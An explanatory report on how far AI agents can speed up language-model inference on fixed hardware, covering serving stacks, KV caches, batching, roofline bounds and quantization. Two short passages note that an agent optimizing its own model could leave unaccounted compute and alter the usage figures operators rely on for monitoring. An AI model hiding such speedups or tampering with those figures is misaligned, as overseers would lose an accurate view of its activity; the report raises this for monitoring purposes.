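# How much AI agents can speed up their own inference on fixed hardware

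## What does it mean for a model to run faster on the same hardware?

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output. A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, mostly on GPUs, chips that carry out many multiplications in parallel. The serving stack is all the software between a user's request and the reply, and its quality greatly affects how much text a given chip produces. *A2Optimizer* (Lee, Jeun and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which software changes alone raised the output per GPU of the model DeepSeek-R1 fourteenfold on one fixed GPU platform. Human engineers used to write all such changes, but AI agents now write many of them. These agents are language models that work through a long task by editing code, running it and acting on the results. Some run on the same model whose serving stack they rewrite. How much they can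 speed up their own inference matters to whoever pays for the chips. It also matters to people who monitor agents, because an unreported speedup leaves computing time that nobody has accounted for.

Fixed hardware means the same chips, memory and network before and after a change. This excludes some prominent speedups, such as OpenAI's "Ultrafast" mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is faster because it runs on Cerebras chips. We can therefore learn little from it about what better software can do.

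### One request, from prompt to reply

A user might send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and get back an answer of 1,000. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through the August 2025 code of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. A web server turns the text into tokens and passes the request to the least busy of several copies of the engine, where it joins a queue. Before each step of the model, a scheduler picks which requests to process. It takes requests already in progress first, then adds new ones as memory allows.

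The request then goes through prefill, in which the model processes all 8,000 prompt tokens together and produces the first token of the answer. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens need to take that token into account. The engine stores these in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

This cache is large. Per token it takes

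2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for key and value, and the heads are parallel units that each keep their own. An invented model with 60 layers, 8 heads of size 128 and two bytes per number needs about a quarter of a megabyte per token, so the 8,000-token prompt fills roughly 2 GB. Real models are in the same range: *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling, gives 10 GB for a single 64,000-token request on a model called Hy3. An Nvidia H100, the GPU in many of the experiments on agents, has 80 GB for weights and caches together. Engines therefore ration the space. vLLM hands it out in blocks of 16 tokens, much as an operating system hands out pages of memory, which avoids reserving room that a request may never use.

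The request is in decode from the second token on, and the remaining 999 tokens take one step each. Each step takes the latest token, reads the model's weights (the trained numbers that define it) and the request's whole KV cache from memory, and produces the next token. When the model produces its end marker or the answer hits a length limit, the engine frees the cache blocks, turns the tokens into text and returns the reply.

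Prefill does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory, so the chip's computing rate usually limits it. Decode does little arithmetic on a lot of data, so memory speed usually limits it, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains. Computing rate and memory speed also set the hardware bound, the shortest time in which a chip could do the work. Because the two phases have different bottlenecks, some operators run them on separate groups of GPUs and send the KV cache from one group to the other.

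A GPU runs a model through kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation or several fused together. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) names the few types of kernel that most language models share. Matrix multiplication applies the weights, attention reads the KV cache, mixture-of-experts kernels route each token to a few of many sub-networks, and sampling picks the next token from the model's probabilities. Kernels take up most of the running time. *LLM-Emu* (2026) places the serving framework between the web interface and the kernel libraries, where it handles admission, scheduling, memory and output. The framework runs on ordinary processors, and the GPU sits idle when the framework is slow.

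Tiny delays add up because they recur in every layer for every token. *Following the Bottleneck* (vLLM, 2026) describes how engineers from AMD and Embedded LLM tuned MiniMax M3, an open-weight model with 60 layers. Generating a 1,000-token answer with it takes about 60,000 passes through a layer, so wasting ten microseconds on each pass would add 0.6 seconds.

### Why many users share one GPU

A decode step for a single user reads the entire model to produce one token and leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. With batching, forty requests can share a step, and the GPU reads the weights once for all forty. Early systems assembled a fixed batch and admitted no new requests until its longest answer was finished. *GAUSS* (2026), a paper on simulating serving systems, credits an engine called Orca with fixing this through continuous batching, in which finished requests leave and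 waiting ones join after every step. Processing a long prompt, called prefill, can still delay the next token for every other request in the batch. Engines now often split the prefill into chunks and run each chunk alongside a decode step, using arithmetic capacity that decode leaves free.

When more users share a GPU, each user's tokens arrive more slowly. As an invented example, suppose each decode step takes 20 milliseconds to read the weights, regardless of the number of users, plus half a millisecond for each user's own cache and arithmetic. With *B* users, a step lasts 20 + 0.5*B* milliseconds and produces one token per user, or *B* tokens in total.

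| Users in the batch | Length of a step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second from the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 ms | 49 | 49 |
| 40 | 40 ms | 25 | 1,000 |
| 160 | 100 ms | 10 | 1,600 |

The last column is throughput, the output tokens per second per GPU summed over all users. The column before it is interactivity, the output tokens per second that one user receives. Going from 1 user to 40 multiplies throughput by twenty and halves interactivity, which most operators would accept. Going from 40 to 160 raises throughput by another 60% but cuts each user's speed by 60%. Throughput on this GPU can't exceed 2,000 tokens per second at any batch size, because each user adds half a millisecond to every step.

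Measurements show the same pattern. With 32 requests in progress on four AMD GPUs, the tuned MiniMax M3 server delivered 342.4 tokens per second per GPU, and a user waited 22.1 milliseconds per token. With 128 requests, four times the load, throughput rose only 1.8 times, to 623.7, while the wait grew to 48.8 milliseconds. Interactivity therefore fell from about 45 tokens per second to about 20. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that when one large model, Kimi K2.6, runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, the gains from serving more users at once run out at about 870 users with 8,000-token prompts and at 130 with 25,000-token prompts.

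Throughput and interactivity can both fall past a certain load. When Lee and colleagues ran GLM-5.3-Flash on eight H100s with default settings, raising the load from 32 to 64 requests cut throughput from 81.9 to 28.8 tokens per second per GPU and interactivity from 151.1 to 42.4. After agents tuned the stack, the same increase in load raised throughput from 124.8 to 144.1, and interactivity stayed at about 197. A server that seems to have reached its hardware limit may therefore be held back by its configuration.

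### Faster at what?

Benchmarks such as MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* now routinely plot throughput against interactivity. Throughput alone can mislead, because an operator can double it without improving any software by letting more users in and making each of them wait. For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *Throughput*, a glossary entry from the firm behind the InferenceX benchmark, recommends comparing throughput at a speed per user that suits the application. A real improvement moves the whole curve, so that the same chips give more total output at the same speed for each user.

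Even then, the size of the speedup depends on where on the curve one measures it. If better code halves the fixed 20 milliseconds in the invented example, a lone user's step shrinks from 20.5 to 10.5 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.95. The same change gives a speedup of 1.33 with 40 users and 1.11 with 160.

The choice of quantity can matter even more. *InferenceBench* (2026) tests how well agents can speed up a model's server on one H100. Its baseline is a plain server written in PyTorch, a general-purpose machine-learning library. Replacing that server with vLLM at default settings, with no agent involved, shortened the wait for the first token of a reply by a factor of 1.25 and the time per later token by a factor of 2.25. Under up to 64 simultaneous requests, it raised the number of requests served per second by a factor of 48.69. All three figures are correct, but quoting any one of them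 as the overall speedup of vLLM over PyTorch would be misleading.

Neither throughput nor interactivity measures the time or computation needed to finish a task. An agent may need a new request to the model each time it reads a file, runs a test or looks at a result. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) gives the example of a task with 30 requests, where one extra second per request adds half a minute. If a change to the agent's own code cuts this to 20 requests of the same size, computation per finished task falls by a third, although the GPU produces tokens no faster. If throughput also rises to 1.5 times its earlier level, the gains multiply, and the same chips finish 2.25 times as many tasks. The two kinds of gain can also conflict, since a compressed model may produce tokens faster but need more of them to finish a task because it makes more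 mistakes.

Much of an agent's computation is repeated because every request in a session includes the history of the earlier ones. An engine that has kept the KV cache of that history needs to process only the new tokens. OpenAI therefore designed its agent software to always add new messages and tool results at the end, which keeps the earlier part reusable, and to limit each tool result to 10,000 tokens by default.

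### Which changes count

Some changes speed up a model by doing the same work with less overhead. For example, most layers of MiniMax M3 contain one sub-network that every token uses and many others that only some tokens use. The first version of the server ran the shared sub-network separately. The engineers then merged it into the kernel that already handled the others, which left the model's arithmetic unchanged but removed the overhead of starting extra kernels and passing intermediate results through memory. Output rose by 30.2% with one request in progress and by 5.6% with 128. As in the invented example, the gain was smaller with more requests because a large batch already spreads this overhead across many requests.

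Other changes alter the work itself but keep the model's answers the same, or nearly so. Examples include quantization (using fewer bits per number), speculative decoding (a small draft model proposes tokens that the main model checks in one pass) and prefix caching (reusing the KV cache of a prompt's beginning). Another example comes from MiniMax M3, in which each layer selects the parts of the earlier text to attend to. Neighbouring layers often selected nearly the same parts, so the engineers had one layer select and the following layers reuse its selection. This cut time per token by about 10% with one request and about 4% under heavy load. The rules of InferenceX's fixed-length test exclude this change because it reduces the work that the model's design calls for, which suggests that people in the field treat it as different in kind from removing waste.

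Another option is to replace the model, either with a smaller one behind the same interface or with a newly trained one. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to take a more direct path through a task, which may well save more computation than any kernel improvement. But the result is a different model, so the savings don't show how fast a given model can run. Below, "speedup" covers cutting waste and changing the work, but not replacing the model.

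There is no sharp line between changing the work a model does and changing the model itself. *InferenceBench* uses two rules to separate them. The tuned server must keep at least 95% of the baseline's accuracy on 500 exam-style questions, and a separate check looks for a substituted model. Both seem necessary, because a good small model might pass the exam and a badly compressed original might fail it. The 95% threshold still allows some loss, so a model that scored 40% before tuning may score 38% after. Lee and colleagues' final systems stayed much closer to the original, with scores on two standard tests that differed from the starting ones by at most 0.23 percentage points. Even optimizations that only remove waste need an accuracy check, because a kernel that adds numbers in a different order rounds them differently, and because buggy code can still run fast. When the MiniMax M3 team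 first split prefill and decode across machines, throughput looked good, but the transfer had garbled the KV cache and the share of correct answers on a set of school mathematics problems fell to about 0.0008.

### An agent's own inference

An agent works on its own inference when it edits the stack that serves the model it runs on. In the main public case, GPT-5.6 Sol, working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, rewrote the production kernels that execute the model and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model that helps serve it. In another, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company's model Mythos got Claude, the model family it belongs to, running on AMD GPUs in three days, and Claude ported or wrote nearly all the kernels. Porting a model to new chips isn't a speedup on fixed hardware, but it involves the same kind of engineering. In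 an earlier, related case, Google DeepMind (2025) used its coding agent AlphaEvolve to make the training of the agent's underlying language models more efficient.

An agent's "own" inference means inference by the model it runs on, not just by one running copy of that model. An inference engine fixes most of its settings and kernels when it starts, so an agent's edit usually takes effect only after a restart. The edit then speeds up later sessions of the same model, and it can also speed up the agent's current task if that task resumes on the edited engine.

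In most published experiments, agents try to speed up a model other than their own. Lee and colleagues had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 work on four open-weight models from other developers. In *InferenceBench*, all the agents, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models, worked on Mistral-7B. One likely reason is that anyone can download and measure an open-weight model, whereas the stacks that serve the leading companies' models are private.

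We can still learn a good deal from these experiments about how agents could speed up their own inference, because the engineering is nearly the same. An agent tunes a matrix multiplication by reading code, running a profiler and trying changes, not by introspection, so it works the same way whether or not the weights are its own. The percentages carry over less well, because a company that has tuned its stack for years has less waste for an agent to remove than a model server on its default settings. But the company can also give the agent records of real traffic that outsiders lack.

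Two consequences arise only when an agent is speeding up its own model. A faster inference stack gives later agents more tokens per hour to spend on the next improvement. The agent is also editing the software that produces the usage figures sent with each reply, which an operator might use to work out what an agent has been doing.

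## How fast could a given chip run a given model?

A chip can't finish a piece of work before it has done all the arithmetic and moved all the data that the work requires. Each requirement sets a minimum time, and the larger minimum is the hardware bound:

time ≥ max(operations ÷ peak computing rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

An operation is one multiplication or one addition, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can move to or from its main memory. The formula uses the larger of the two times rather than their sum because a chip can calculate with some numbers while it fetches the next ones. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook How To Scale Your Model, explains that a program that never overlaps the two takes the sum, which is at most twice the larger time. So when a program takes five times its bound, poor overlap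 can't be the only reason.

Headroom is the current running time divided by the bound. A kernel that takes 10 microseconds and has a bound of 4 microseconds has a headroom of 2.5, so no rewrite that does the same work on the same chip can speed it up by more than a factor of 2.5.

### Operations per byte

Whether arithmetic or memory sets the bound depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. Multiplying two lists of 16-bit numbers pair by pair and adding up the results takes about two operations for every four bytes, or half an operation per byte. Applying a model's weights to a batch of tokens can do much better. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and each token in the batch needs one multiplication and one addition with it, so the intensity is about equal to the number of tokens. (This holds while the batch is small compared with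 the sides of the weight matrix, which usually run to thousands.)

A chip has a matching ratio, its peak computing rate divided by its memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's specification for the H100 lists 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but the chip reaches the second figure only on matrices with zeros in a regular pattern. For ordinary matrices the peak is half as high, about 989 trillion, which gives a ratio of 295 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits the H100's speed below that intensity, and compute limits it above. Using the 1,979 figure for ordinary matrices would put the crossover at 591 and overstate the attainable speed of compute-limited work by a factor of two.

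Engineers draw this as a roofline plot, with intensity on the horizontal axis and operations per second on the vertical one. The highest attainable speed rises with intensity while memory is the limit, then stays flat at the peak computing rate. A measured program is a point under this roof, and its headroom is the roof's height at that intensity divided by the point's height.

Prefill and single-user decode sit far apart on the plot. Prefill of a 2,000-token prompt uses each weight 2,000 times per read, which puts it well to the right of 295. Decode for one user uses each weight once per step. *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule as two operations per weight divided by the bytes per weight, which is one operation per byte at 16 bits. Model size cancels out, so a larger model is slower but keeps the chip no busier.

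### A 7-billion-parameter model with one user

Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model, has 15.23 GB of weights in 16-bit numbers. With a history of 2,048 tokens, its KV cache adds 0.118 GB. To read both, an H100 needs at least

(15.23 + 0.118) GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second = 4.58 milliseconds,

so it can't give a single user more than 218 tokens per second. The arithmetic for the weights takes only 0.015 milliseconds. Even with perfect software, the arithmetic units would sit idle for more than 99% of the step, and a 1,000-token answer would take 4.6 seconds. The prompt is cheap by comparison. Prefill of 2,048 tokens needs roughly 30 milliseconds of arithmetic, which makes a prompt token about three hundred times cheaper than a token of the answer.

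The byte counts come from the tables in Chen (2026), *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*. A diagram in the same paper gives 13.16 GB per step, which would lower the bound to 3.93 milliseconds, but that figure covers only the model's 28 layers. It leaves out two large weight tables, one that turns input tokens into numbers and one that turns the last layer's output into a score for every possible next token. A decode step reads one row of the input table and all of the output table, so the true traffic is probably around 14 GB and the bound about 4.3 milliseconds. The calculations below use 15.23 GB to match Chen's measurements.

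### Adding users

More users share each reading of the weights. The same formula gives these limits for one H100 when every user has a 2,048-token history:

| Users | Data read per step | Memory time | Arithmetic time | Highest possible throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3 GB | 4.58 ms | 0.015 ms | 218 tokens/s |
| 32 | 19.0 GB | 5.67 ms | 0.49 ms | 5,600 tokens/s |
| 295 | 50.0 GB | 14.9 ms | 4.5 ms | 19,700 tokens/s |
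| 512 | 75.6 GB | 22.6 ms | 7.9 ms | 22,700 tokens/s |

At 295 users, the crossover point, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic each take about 4.5 milliseconds. But reading the 295 KV caches takes another 10.4 milliseconds, so memory still limits the step. Batching doesn't help with the caches because each user has a separate one. Patel and Singh (2026) conclude in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that attention during decode stays limited by memory at any batch size.

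For Qwen-2.5-7B, once a user's history passes about 900 tokens, reading their cache takes longer than doing their share of the arithmetic. Agents' histories are usually far longer than this, so no batch size makes compute the limit for the decode step as a whole. The often-quoted crossover at a batch of about 300 tokens is correct for the weight multiplications alone. Memory capacity also limits the batch, because the caches and weights fill the chip's 80 GB at about 550 users.

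The size of the cache depends heavily on the design of the model's attention layers. Patel and Singh calculate that a 128,000-token history takes 68.7 GB in Llama 2 7B, five times as much as the weights. In Llama 3 8B it takes 17.2 GB, because groups of attention heads share keys and values. An agent that tunes the serving stack can't alter this design without changing the model.

### How close measured speeds come

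Chen timed single-user decode on four Nvidia GPUs, from the L4, a small data-centre card with 300 GB per second of bandwidth, up to the H100. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four history lengths between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens made 48 combinations. Four of these ran out of memory on the L4, which left 44. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B with the shortest history, where each measured time is the median of 30 steps:

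| GPU | Bandwidth | Bound | Measured step | Share of the bound reached | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 51.17 ms | 63.15 ms | 81% | 1.2 |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 17.78 ms | 24.58 ms | 72% | 1.4 |
| A100 | 2,039 GB/s | 7.54 ms | 24.24 ms | 31% | 3.2 |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 4.58 ms | 16.97 ms | 27% | 3.7 |

The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but was only 3.7 times as fast, and the A100 was barely faster than the L40S. The pattern holds across all 44 combinations, with median speeds of 69% of the bound on the L4 and 26% on the H100. Faster memory shortens only the time a step spends reading memory, so the rest of the step takes up a larger share of the total time.

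Launch overhead accounts for some of the remaining time. The server's CPU has to start each kernel on the GPU, which it does about 283 times per decode step for this model. Nvidia's CUDA Graphs feature records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single command, without changing the kernels. Chen decided in advance to reject the launch explanation if replaying sped up the H100 by less than about 1.15x or the L4 by more than that. In ten sessions on the H100, replaying cut the average step from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds, a 1.26x speedup. On the L4, the speedup was 1.03x. An earlier draft of the paper reported 1.72x for the H100, based on one session in which the version without CUDA Graphs happened to run slowly.

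The measurements only partly support Chen's conclusion that launch overhead is the binding constraint on the H100 in this setting. Replaying removed 3.05 milliseconds of the 10.25-millisecond gap between 14.83 milliseconds and the bound, so about 70% of the gap remained. Another diagram in the paper shows 11.0 milliseconds of the step going to launches and 3.8 to work on the GPU. That can't be right, because the GPU needs more than 3.8 milliseconds just to read the weights, by either byte count. It isn't clear what takes up the remaining time. The profiler that might have shown it needs access to the host machine, which the cloud provider didn't allow.

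The effect of launches also shrinks quickly when the GPU has more to do. With four users on the H100, replay gave a speedup of 1.11 times at 2,048 tokens of history and 1.04 times at 16,384. With replay on, going from one user to four lengthened the step by only a quarter, so throughput rose 3.2 times, a far larger gain than replay gave.

All of these results come from a research setup in which Chen ran general-purpose PyTorch code on rented GPUs, mostly for one user at a time. Tuned production servers should start much closer to the bound than 27%, because serving engines such as vLLM already replay recorded kernels. *InferenceBench* gives a rough idea of how much closer, since switching from PyTorch to vLLM cut its time per token 2.25-fold. For a version of the same model, Mistral-7B, Chen found a headroom of 4.1 on an H100 with a short history. If Chen's PyTorch server and the one in *InferenceBench*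 were about equally slow, which nobody has checked, an agent that starts from vLLM would have a headroom of about 1.8 for a single user.

### Models on several chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, and splitting them adds a cost that the simple formula lacks. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, add it as a third term in a model they call LIMINAL:

time per step = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + exposed delay

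Exposed delay is time the chips spend waiting, unable to do other useful work. When several chips share a layer, each computes a partial result, and they must combine these results before continuing. Davies and colleagues assume three such exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds in a group of more than 16. They apply their performance model to a hypothetical chip that resembles Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, with 96 GB of memory and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and assume that weights are stored in 8 bits.

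Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, so it needs 378 exchanges per token. Spread over 128 of these chips, it could generate at most 776 tokens per second for one user, or one every 1.29 milliseconds, of which the exchanges take 0.57 milliseconds. With eight chips the limit is 86 tokens per second, so sixteen times the total bandwidth gives nine times the speed. Doubling or quadrupling each chip's bandwidth would still help a lot, but beyond that the chips would spend most of each step waiting for one another.

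Real exchanges can take far longer than 1.5 microseconds. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives a fixed delay of 30 microseconds for one common method in Nvidia's communication library on a machine with eight H100s, even when the chips exchange a single byte. At 30 microseconds each, 378 exchanges would take 11.3 milliseconds, about as long as eight of the imagined chips need for the rest of the step. It's hard to decide whether this delay belongs in the hardware bound. Part of it probably comes from software, so a bound that includes the full delay would understate what an agent could gain by rewriting that software. But a bound based on 0.2 microseconds assumes connections that Davies and colleagues take from other kinds of fast hardware, and GPU owners may never get delays that short.

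LIMINAL also shows that memory capacity can stop the batch from growing long before compute becomes the limit. One user with a 64,000-token history adds 15.75 GB of cache to Llama 3 405B's roughly 377 GB of weights, so eight of the imagined chips have room for about two dozen such users. Even 32 users would require only 45 operations per byte, far below the chip's crossover of about 560. Compute does become the limit in a few cases that Davies and colleagues examine, such as when DeepSeekV3, which has a very compact cache, serves a large batch with short histories.

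Spreading one copy of a model across all of a machine's chips leaves more room for caches and gives each user more bandwidth, but it adds delay. An agent can change this layout without changing any kernels, and each layout has its own bound on speed. The headroom for a whole machine is therefore the gap between its current speed and the best layout's bound, and finding that layout requires a search.

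### Deriving a bound from source code

Counting operations and bytes by hand is manageable for one model with a familiar design, but not for the thousands of different kernels that agents now rewrite. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a project at Nvidia, automates the count.

A language model first translates a program written in PyTorch or JAX (another machine-learning library) into a restricted language of simple loops. SOLAR runs both versions and compares their outputs, and the language model tries again if they differ. An ordinary, non-AI program then turns the loops into formulas that show the size of every array and which operations use it. SOLAR calculates the numbers of operations and bytes from these formulas by multiplication, then uses the roofline formula to convert them into a time.

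Huang and colleagues use the language model only for translation because it's unreliable at the other steps. When they asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 for the counts directly, it got 83% of 270 test problems right, and 20 of its 46 mistakes were off by more than a factor of ten. On problems taken from parts of whole models, it got only 38% right. A wrong translation can still pass the check if the test inputs don't expose the error.

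SOLAR gives three versions of each bound. The first assumes that each operation writes its result to main memory and the next reads it back. The second fuses neighbouring operations, so that intermediate results stay on the chip. In an example with two matrix multiplications, fusion cuts the data moved from 2.03 to 0.99 MB and the bound from 1.00 to 0.82 microseconds, at which point arithmetic becomes the limit. The third version also fuses operations, but accounts for the limited size of on-chip memory. Only the fused versions can serve as limits for a whole program, because a good fused kernel can run faster than the first bound allows.

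The 270 problems come from KernelBench, a collection of PyTorch programs for testing AI-written kernels. Relative to the simple fused bound on an H100, ordinary PyTorch had an average headroom of 4.3 on single operations and 10.2 on full models. PyTorch's built-in compiler reduced these averages to 3.7 and 4.8. Switching on the compiler therefore makes full models about twice as fast, and an agent's speedup means little unless the baseline already uses it. Headroom was largest on medium-sized parts of models, at 54.6, and the compiler reduced it only to 47.7.

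### Where simple bounds go wrong

Much of that headroom may not exist. The simple bound assumes that a chip reads each number from main memory once and then keeps it close to the arithmetic units for as long as it's needed. On-chip memory is too small for that, so a kernel has to cut a large matrix into tiles and read some numbers again for each tile. When Huang and colleagues accounted for this, the average headroom on KernelBench's single operations fell from 4.3 to 1.9.

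The peak rates in a specification are also optimistic. H100s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their stated computing rate, according to *How To Scale Your Model*. Chips also slow down when they get hot or hit a power limit, which an operator can set below the H100's maximum of 700 watts. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores AI-written kernels against SOLAR's bounds, partly accounts for this by fixing the clock speed of its GPUs during tests and calculating the bounds for a set clock speed. Bi and colleagues measure each device's top computing rate and bandwidth instead of copying them from a data sheet. Either approach gives a bound that a good kernel might reach.

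Davies and colleagues tested their performance model, LIMINAL, on one large multiplication from Llama 3 405B. It predicted 146 microseconds on an H100, but the real chip took 736. They attribute much of the gap to kernel launches and to software that didn't request data early enough. A better program could remove some of that delay, so the fivefold headroom may be real. They also compared LIMINAL with a detailed simulation of a commercial chip, which gave between 44% and 64% of LIMINAL's speed on three models. If that simulation is right, even excellent software on such a chip would reach only about half the speed LIMINAL predicts. The simple bound doesn't separate delays that software can remove from those built into the chip.

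A bound can also underestimate the achievable speed, in which case a correct program can beat it. SOLAR accounts for the sizes of arrays but not the numbers in them. If a matrix is mostly zeros or repeated values, a kernel can skip or compress some of the work included in the bound.

Mixture-of-experts models raise a similar problem because the weights the chip needs depend on the input. LIMINAL counts all of DeepSeekV3's weights as read at every step, although each token uses only 8 of the 256 selectable sub-networks in a layer. A server that reads only the selected weights could therefore run many times faster than LIMINAL's limit of 52 tokens per second for one user on eight chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* count only the weights in use for GLM-5, another mixture-of-experts model. At 4 bits per weight, these come to about 21 GB per token, so eight Nvidia B200s with a combined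 memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second could give one user up to 3,047 tokens per second. This bound is optimistic because it leaves out delays between chips. At 30 microseconds each, eleven exchanges between chips would take as long as the bound allows for a whole token.

A bound also holds only for one way of doing the calculation. DeepSeek's attention layers multiply a chain of four arrays, and Huang and colleagues found that the best order needs about half as many operations as working from left to right. Both orders give the same result apart from rounding, so an agent that finds the better one can beat a bound calculated for the worse one. Storing the weights in fewer bits lowers the bound much further. With roughly 4-bit weights, Chen's fastest L4 step took 17.36 milliseconds, about a third of the bound for 16-bit weights.

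Timing can also mislead when a test runs the same small kernel repeatedly. The data may still be in the chip's fast cache from the previous run, which makes the kernel seem to exceed the bandwidth of main memory, so Lin and colleagues clear the cache before every timed run. If a kernel still appears faster than its bound, they review both the bound and the kernel, because the measured time alone doesn't show whether the cause is a clever shortcut, a miscounted bound, or code that skips the work.

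## How far can quantization, speculative decoding and caching move the limit?

Quantization, speculative decoding and prefix caching lower the hardware bound, so a server that uses them can beat the limits calculated above for 16-bit Qwen-2.5-7B. However, quantization reduces accuracy, speculative decoding requires extra arithmetic, and prefix caching uses memory.

### Quantization: fewer bytes per weight

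To store 16-bit weights in 4 bits, a program splits them into groups, often of 128, and gives each group a scale. It divides each weight by its group's scale and rounds the result to one of 16 levels. When the model runs, a kernel multiplies the levels by the scale to recover roughly the original weights. Plain rounding makes some models much less accurate. Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, reduce this loss without retraining the model. Both first run sample text through the model. GPTQ uses the results to choose roundings that change each layer's output as little as possible, and AWQ uses them to protect the weights that affect the output most.

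Nearly all of the minimum time for a single user's decode step goes to reading weights, so cutting the weights to a quarter of their bytes should make decoding almost four times as fast. For Qwen-2.5-7B on an L4, the minimum falls from 51.17 to 13.09 milliseconds, a factor of 3.9. Real files shrink a little less than fourfold, because the quantization scales take up space and the tools usually leave some layers at 16 bits. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Accuracy* that the models they compressed shrank by a factor of about 3.4.

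Chen timed three 4-bit implementations on the L4 with a 2,048-token history:

| Weights and software | Measured step | Speedup over 16-bit | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 62.32 ms | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| 4-bit, bitsandbytes | 59.36 ms | 1.05 | 4.5 |
| 4-bit, AutoAWQ with Marlin kernels | 45.24 ms | 1.38 | 3.5 |
| 4-bit, ExLlamaV2 | 17.36 ms | 3.59 | 1.3 |

The three compressed versions have nearly the same number of bits per weight, so the kernels must account for most of the difference. The bitsandbytes library converts the weights back to 16 bits before it multiplies, which adds memory traffic and kernel launches. Marlin multiplies the packed weights directly, but it is tuned for an older generation of Nvidia chips. ExLlamaV2 has kernels tuned for the L4's generation. An agent that took over a server running bitsandbytes on an L4 could make decode 3.4 times faster by switching libraries,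 without going below 4 bits.

The gain shrinks when many users share the chip, because compressing the weights leaves the users' KV caches the same size. With 32 users on an H100, each with a 2,048-token history, a step reads 7.6 GB instead of 19.0, a factor of 2.5. At 295 users it reads 38.6 GB instead of 50.0, a factor of 1.3, but this might save no time because these methods still do the arithmetic in 16 bits. The multiplications with the weights then need 4.5 milliseconds of arithmetic however quickly the weights arrive, so the step gets faster only if the chip can read caches while it does this arithmetic. With 4-bit weights, arithmetic becomes the limit for these multiplications at about 74 users instead of 295.

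Some methods also quantize activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers. The chip can then do the arithmetic in fewer bits, which is faster on many GPUs. This helps with prefill and large batches, where quantizing only the weights gives little speedup.

### What fewer bits do to the answers

Quantizing a model to 8 bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly. *Towards Green AI* (2026), which tested older models of up to about 7 billion parameters, found accuracy within 2.5% of the original in most cases. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that models with 8-bit weights, activations and KV cache often matched the 16-bit originals. When all three were quantized to 4 bits, accuracy could fall and reasoning could grow longer.

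Compressing only the weights to 4 bits is safer. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, gave several compressed models six tests of mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning. Qwen3-30B averaged 74.8% at 16 bits and between 74.1% and 77.3% with four 4-bit methods. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 72.5% at 16 bits, 61.2% with plain rounding, and above 70% with each of the better methods. Most of the tests had only 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

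Besides losing accuracy, compressed models tend to reason at greater length before they answer. Lian and colleagues found that 4-bit models, excluding those quantized by plain rounding, wrote 4% to 14% more reasoning tokens on average. On one set of problems, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds and the original took 285, although the 4-bit kernels produced 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second. A benchmark that measured only tokens per second would show this as a speedup.

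Three bits seem to be too few for most purposes. Qwen3-4B's average fell to between 45.7% and 67.1%, depending on the method, and in the worst case its reasoning became almost four times as long. The larger model held up better, averaging 64.4% to 74.7%. The choice of sample text matters a lot at this level. When Lian and colleagues replaced Wikipedia text with mathematical reasoning written by the original model, the 3-bit Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 28% to 65%, and its reasoning shrank from 30,000 to 12,000 tokens. An agent could easily make that kind of change.

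Quantizing below 4 bits may not even save memory. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) tested a nominally 2-bit version of a Qwen3-30B model that actually took up 7.23 bits per weight, because it needed lookup tables for each of the model's many sub-networks. Its accuracy on 40 mathematics problems was 50%, compared with 65% for a 4-bit version.

Long tasks with tools are a harder test, since one error can affect every later step. In a multi-turn test of tool use by Lian and colleagues, 4-bit weights lowered Qwen3-30B's score only from 55.9% to 54.1%, and 3-bit weights lowered it to 47.3%. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a less favourable result from Dong and colleagues, who found that 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on tool use but 10% to 15% on realistic applications.

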